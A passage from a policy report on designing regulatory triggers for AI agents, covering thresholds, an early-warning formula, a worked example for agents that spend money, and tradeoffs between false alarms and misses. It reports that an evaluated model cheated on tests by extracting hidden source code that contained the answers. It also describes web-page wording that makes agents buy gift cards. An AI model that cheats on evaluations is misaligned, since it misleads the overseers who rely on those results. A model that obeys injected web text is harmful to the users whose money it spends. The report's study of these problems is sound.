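The right indicator depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests, because a model that can help design pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists. The government can wait to help workers until it observes effects on jobs and wages, provided it has built the programmes beforehand. Support for research needs no trigger.

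*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) covers the action and the responsible body in more detail. It borrows from bank regulation to propose a warning system for the AI that companies use internally. Mehta argues that discovering a risk does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Under the proposal, a government office would pass each company's report to a working group for that type of threat, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. Each group would be independent of the company that sent the report and would have agreed its immediate steps in advance, such as cutting a model off from the network. Mehta suggests a voluntary pilot because the American agencies that would run the system have no power to demand the reports.

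### Automatic action, a presumption or a duty to review

A regulator can choose how firmly the threshold binds everyone.

| Form | What happens at the threshold | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | Duties start without a further decision | Cheap duties that are easy to reverse | A faulty reading imposes them anyway |
| Rebuttable presumption | Duties start unless the firm shows they are unnecessary | Cases where the firm has the best evidence | Long legal arguments |
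| Duty to review | The regulator must decide by a set date and give reasons | Responses that depend on circumstances | The regulator reviews and does nothing |

Xavier proposes automatic triggers, which seems reasonable when they lead to closer human oversight. Automatic suspension is riskier, because a faulty test could take a useful product off the market without any official deciding to remove it.

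A presumption, like the one the EU attaches to training compute, puts the burden of proof on the company. The duties should apply while the regulator considers the company's case, or companies will have a reason to delay.

Under a duty to review, officials make the final decision but must explain it, as they do with the bank capital buffer. Mehta wants the same "guided discretion" for AI, based on a public index of how fast leading developers' systems are growing in power and reach. Under this proposal, the usual level of safeguards would follow a trend measured over a few weeks or quarters, but a single dangerous test result could trigger tighter safeguards at once.

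A sensible design for agents would make reporting automatic, create a presumption that costly safeguards apply, and require a named official's decision before the regulator stops a product.

### Have developers kept their own triggers?

AI developers already have triggers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments". The developer promises to take stated precautions if a model reaches a stated level of capability. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological weapons, the developer would strengthen security, restrict the model's use and monitor it in real time. In its framework, Amazon commits not to release a model that crosses one of its critical thresholds unless appropriate safeguards are in place.

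Several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. This counts modestly in their favour, because they ran the tests and published unwelcome results. Checking whether they then kept their promises is harder, because outsiders would have to inspect the safeguards as well as read the announcements.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of several systems of AI governance, credits the leading developers with building more safety infrastructure than any law required. But the companies alone write and revise the commitments, define the risks and choose the tests. When one company lowers its standards, its competitors have a commercial reason to follow. The weak part of these triggers is therefore the responsible body, because the company that must act also bears the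 cost of acting and can change the threshold.

Outside evaluators provide useful but limited help. In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own framework. METR's confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

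### The early-warning formula

The threshold formula from the start of the planning process is easier to reuse in symbols. If officials expect serious harm when an indicator reaches *H*, the indicator doubles every *d* months and the regulator needs *L* months to respond, the indicator will double *L*/*d* times before firms obey the new rule. The regulator therefore has to start work when the indicator stands at *T*:

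T = H × 2^(−L/d)

If *H* is 40 hours of autonomous work and *L* is twelve months, the threshold depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Doublings in twelve months | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | About 12 hours |
| 4 months | 3 | 5 hours |
| 3 months | 4 | 2.5 hours |

Leading models reached time horizons of about 40 hours on METR's tests in November 2026, so the past year can serve as a rough check. A year earlier, METR had estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A regulator with twelve months of work to do would have started then if it assumed a three-month doubling time, and would have finished just in time. If it had relied on METR's original estimate of seven months, it would have waited until February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours. It would then have had only nine months to do the work.

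This is one case, judged with hindsight and based on rough figures. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ranged from 75 minutes to almost six hours. A regulator that waited for the low end to exceed 2.5 hours would have started later. Faisal gives a more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, which would put the threshold at about four hours.

Errors in the indicator translate into lost or gained time:

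error in months = d × log₂(error factor)

ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. If horizons double every three months, the trigger could go off 3.6 months too early or too late.

The response time *L* has to include the time it takes to measure capabilities. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and sometimes publishes the result much later. The regulator can shorten the rest of the response by drafting its rules in advance. If this cuts *L* from twelve months to six, the threshold for a three-month doubling time rises from 2.5 hours to 10 hours. The regulator can then wait for better evidence and is less likely to act on a false alarm.

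The formula also assumes that every doubling takes the same time, although Fithian showed that the early doublings were unusually easy. Difficulty rises more regularly with task length above half an hour, so the thresholds in the table are more reliable than lower ones would be. But a doubling time that includes the easy early doublings may be too short.

### Choosing the level of harm

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks grow gradually while a threshold draws a sharp line. No experiment can prove that harm begins at 40 hours, so officials have to decide how much harm is too much. A consumer regulator might tolerate agents that occasionally buy the wrong item but not agents that empty savings accounts. Xavier has senior officials approve such thresholds, which seems right because the decision is partly about values.

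It is also unclear how hours on a test relate to hours of ordinary work. Naam argues that projections from METR's results are at least 33 times too long for ordinary work. If that is right, and harm starts when agents can do 40 hours of such work, *H* could be over 1,000 hours on METR's scale. Cotra offers evidence in the other direction. By early 2026, agents had completed some very well-specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested.

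A modest mistake about *H* may matter less than it seems. Doubling *H* delays the trigger by one doubling time, so if *d* is three months, choosing 80 hours instead of 40 delays it by three months. A mistake by a factor of 33 would shift the trigger by about fifteen months. Officials should therefore worry more about choosing the right kind of task than about the exact number of hours.

### Notice before launch

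The formula fails when adoption jumps at launch, as it did with Muse, so the regulator needs to see the launch plan.

A rule might require a provider to notify the regulator 90 days before it offers more than 250,000 people in Britain an agent that can spend money. The notice would cover how many people will get the offer, how many the provider expects to accept, and how much the agent can spend. An update that lets an existing agent spend money, or spend it without asking the user, would count as offering a new agent.

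Ninety days' notice is enough only if the regulator has already drafted the rules and just needs to decide whether they apply. The regulator could also ask for a staged launch, in which the company starts with 250,000 people and reports a month of disputed purchases before expanding. Either requirement would delay useful products, and companies would want assurance that their plans stay confidential. A notice requirement would also miss agents that people build for themselves from freely available models.

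### A worked example: agents that spend money

The following trigger covers personal agents that can make payments. Every number in it is illustrative.

For capability, the regulator has a private set of realistic shopping and household tasks. Independent testers find the length of task, in human time, that an agent completes correctly 80% of the time. Officials judge that widely used agents able to handle eight-hour tasks should need the regulator's approval. The rules already exist in draft, so the response time is four months: one to confirm the reading, one to decide and two for firms to comply. With a doubling time of four months:

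8 hours × 2^(−4/4) = 4 hours

To measure adoption, the regulator counts British users who let the agent pay without confirming each purchase, plus those the provider expects to gain within six months. The threshold is 500,000 users.

| | Under 500,000 users | 500,000 users or more |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks under 4 hours | Reporting: quarterly figures on users, payments and disputes, and prompt notice of serious incidents | Safeguards: reporting, plus default spending limits and refunds for unauthorised purchases |
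| Tasks of 4 hours or more | Testing: reporting, plus independent tests before each major update | Approval: all the other duties, plus the regulator's consent before the provider adds users or spending powers |

Spending limits and refunds can contain the many small mistakes that a weak agent with many users will make. Tests are more useful for a strong agent with few users, because it is more likely to cause unfamiliar problems.

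An agent meets the capability threshold only if it passes four hours on two different sets of tasks. The user count is a monthly average, except in a launch notice, which takes effect immediately. The payments division confirms each time a threshold is crossed, and its director decides whether to require approval and publishes the reasons. Reporting starts automatically, but firms can contest the testing and safeguards. The safeguards end once the number of users has stayed below 400,000 for a year. Capability rarely falls, so the director instead reviews each year whether testing is still needed.

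Suppose a provider expects 600,000 people to let its new agent make payments, so it spends £2 million on spending limits and a refund system. Six months later, only 90,000 have done so. Under the rule for standing down, the duties would last another six months, which is hard to justify when the forecast was wrong. The trigger should instead end the duties at the first quarterly report after a forecast fails. The provider still loses money, though it can reuse the refund system if its agent becomes popular.

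A threshold applied to each company separately can miss a risk that several companies share. Suppose twelve companies build agents on the same model, and each has 60,000 users who allow payments. None comes near the threshold, but together they have 720,000 such users. A fraudster discovers wording on a web page that makes the model buy gift cards, and it works on all twelve agents. Mehta warns about such shared weaknesses, which can spread across companies before any one company's review catches up. The trigger needs a combined threshold for agents built on the same model. It also needs a backstop, such as a review within a week of any incident that costs customers more than £1 million in total.

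Reasonable measurements of the same model's capabilities can differ widely. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer, that its time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above a 12-hour threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
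| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied on other test results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Counting cheating as failure also lowers the scores of agents that cheat more, so they could face lighter duties than equally able agents that follow the rules. The worked example should therefore use the rate of cheating as a separate indicator.

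The trigger should also specify in advance which figure activates each requirement. Testing duties could start when the upper end of the range passes four hours, and approval could be required only when the central estimate does. If a company disputes the score, a second evaluator could repeat the test within 30 days while the existing duties continue.

### Balancing false alarms against misses

Lowering a threshold catches more real dangers but also causes more false alarms. If *p* is the chance that a danger is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, then acting is cheaper on average when:

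p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a real danger does nine times as much harm as acting on a false alarm, the regulator should act whenever the probability of danger is above 10%. Asking a company for data places little burden on it, so a small chance of danger is enough to justify the request. Banning its product requires a much higher probability, unless the possible harm is enormous.

*The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for governing language models, bases its triggers on probabilities. Its initial thresholds would start closer monitoring at a 10% chance that a risk score reaches 0.2, a regulatory review at a 5% chance that it reaches 0.5, and an emergency response at a 1% chance that it reaches 0.8. Requiring less certainty for more serious dangers makes sense, but 99 out of 100 emergency responses triggered at exactly a 1% chance would be unnecessary, so the response would have to be brief and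 reversible.

The proposal's later numbers are less convincing. They are supposed to make the thresholds more sensitive as institutions gain experience, but the scores that trigger monitoring and review rise to 0.3 and 0.6. Only the emergency score falls, to 0.75, and the probability required for an emergency rises to 5%.

Officials may also underestimate the cost of false alarms. Sarma and colleagues note that the costs of premature rules are often spread out and delayed. Large companies can absorb compliance costs that small ones can't, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. A failure to prepare for a disaster is much easier to see. Under deep uncertainty nobody knows *p*, but officials can still use the formula to work out how likely a danger would have to be to justify acting. They can then ask whether anyone believes it is that likely.

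### RAND's caution and other objections

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, advise against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. AI systems have passed professional exams, mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years and spread rapidly among consumers, yet no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. The RAND team thinks this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people disagree about what reaching a milestone means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

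The history is weaker evidence against triggers than it appears, because no law required anyone to act when a model passed a professional exam. It shows only that impressive results alone don't prompt governments to act. The EU's Digital Services Act does attach duties to rapid adoption, and the Commission did act under it, although late. Governments can also act against a single model. In mid-2026 the American government was blocking Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

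RAND's point about circumstances is stronger. For serious measures, it favours a trigger that requires officials to conduct a review over one that imposes the measures automatically. Sarma and colleagues themselves recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. These triggers require officials to reconsider their assumptions without fixing their conclusion in advance.

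Thresholds are hard to set, which is a good reason to make them easy to change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls for thresholds that officials can readily update, and Mehta proposes revising the reporting system at least once a year, with an emergency route for new risks.

Mehta also suggests a measure that would adjust itself:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

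Autonomy and reach scores run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems at the time. The scale therefore adjusts as the technology advances, but an agent's score would fall when a rival overtook it, even if the agent was no less dangerous. Multiplying the factors also hides what kind of problem the regulator faces. With equal compute, an agent with autonomy of 0.9 and reach of 0.1 gets the same score as one with autonomy of 0.1 and reach of 0.9. In the worked example, one of those agents would need testing and the other spending limits and refunds.

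Companies may also try to stay below the threshold. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies can split a system into modules, rebrand it or move functions elsewhere to avoid stricter rules without making anything safer. The argument is mainly theoretical, but the incentive is clear. A provider with 499,000 users could launch a second agent under another name to stay below the threshold. Counting users across a corporate group would prevent this. Duties that rise gradually would also help, because a company would gain less by staying just below the threshold.

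Using several indicators makes it harder to tune a product to one test. Suppose that each of three indicators gives a false alarm 10% of the time and misses a real danger 30% of the time, and that their errors are independent:

| The regulator acts when | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any indicator signals danger | 27% | 3% |
| At least two do | 3% | 22% |
| All three do | 0.1% | 66% |

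Requiring two signals is better on both counts than relying on one. A regulator could open a review after any single signal and impose costly duties after two. But real indicators are less independent than this. Three tests built from similar software tasks would probably all miss an agent that is unusually good at deceiving shoppers.

Independent measurement makes it harder for companies to choose flattering results, but evaluators still need access to the systems and sufficiently difficult tests. METR's agreement with OpenAI shows how conditional that access can be. Kinniment and colleagues found that the relevant abilities are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. A trigger may therefore lose its indicator when the regulator needs it most. As a precaution, the regulator could treat the loss of a reliable measurement as a reason for review in itself.

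Reassessment duties can make officials meet and publish reasons, but they can't give officials powers they lack or make them decide well. After Exercise Cygnus, the existence of a follow-up board reassured a minister even though the work had stalled.

### Checking a trigger someone else has written

1. Does it have all eight parts, including a deadline that binds the regulator as well as the company?
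2. Would the indicator change before people suffer harm, or only afterwards?
3. Who produces the data, who checks it, and who would gain from altering it?
4. Do its authors explain how they chose the level of harm, the doubling time and the response time? Recalculate the threshold with a doubling time half as long.
5. Has this regulator ever responded as quickly as the trigger assumes?
6. Do the instructions for measurement cover cheating, wide error ranges and changes to the test?
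7. What would happen if a company launched an agent to millions of people next month?
8. How could a company stay just below the threshold without making its product safer?
9. What would the trigger have done in a known false alarm and a known miss?
10. When do the duties end, and who can change the threshold?
11. If the indicator crossed the threshold tomorrow, would the responsible body have the legal powers, the staff and a draft rule ready?
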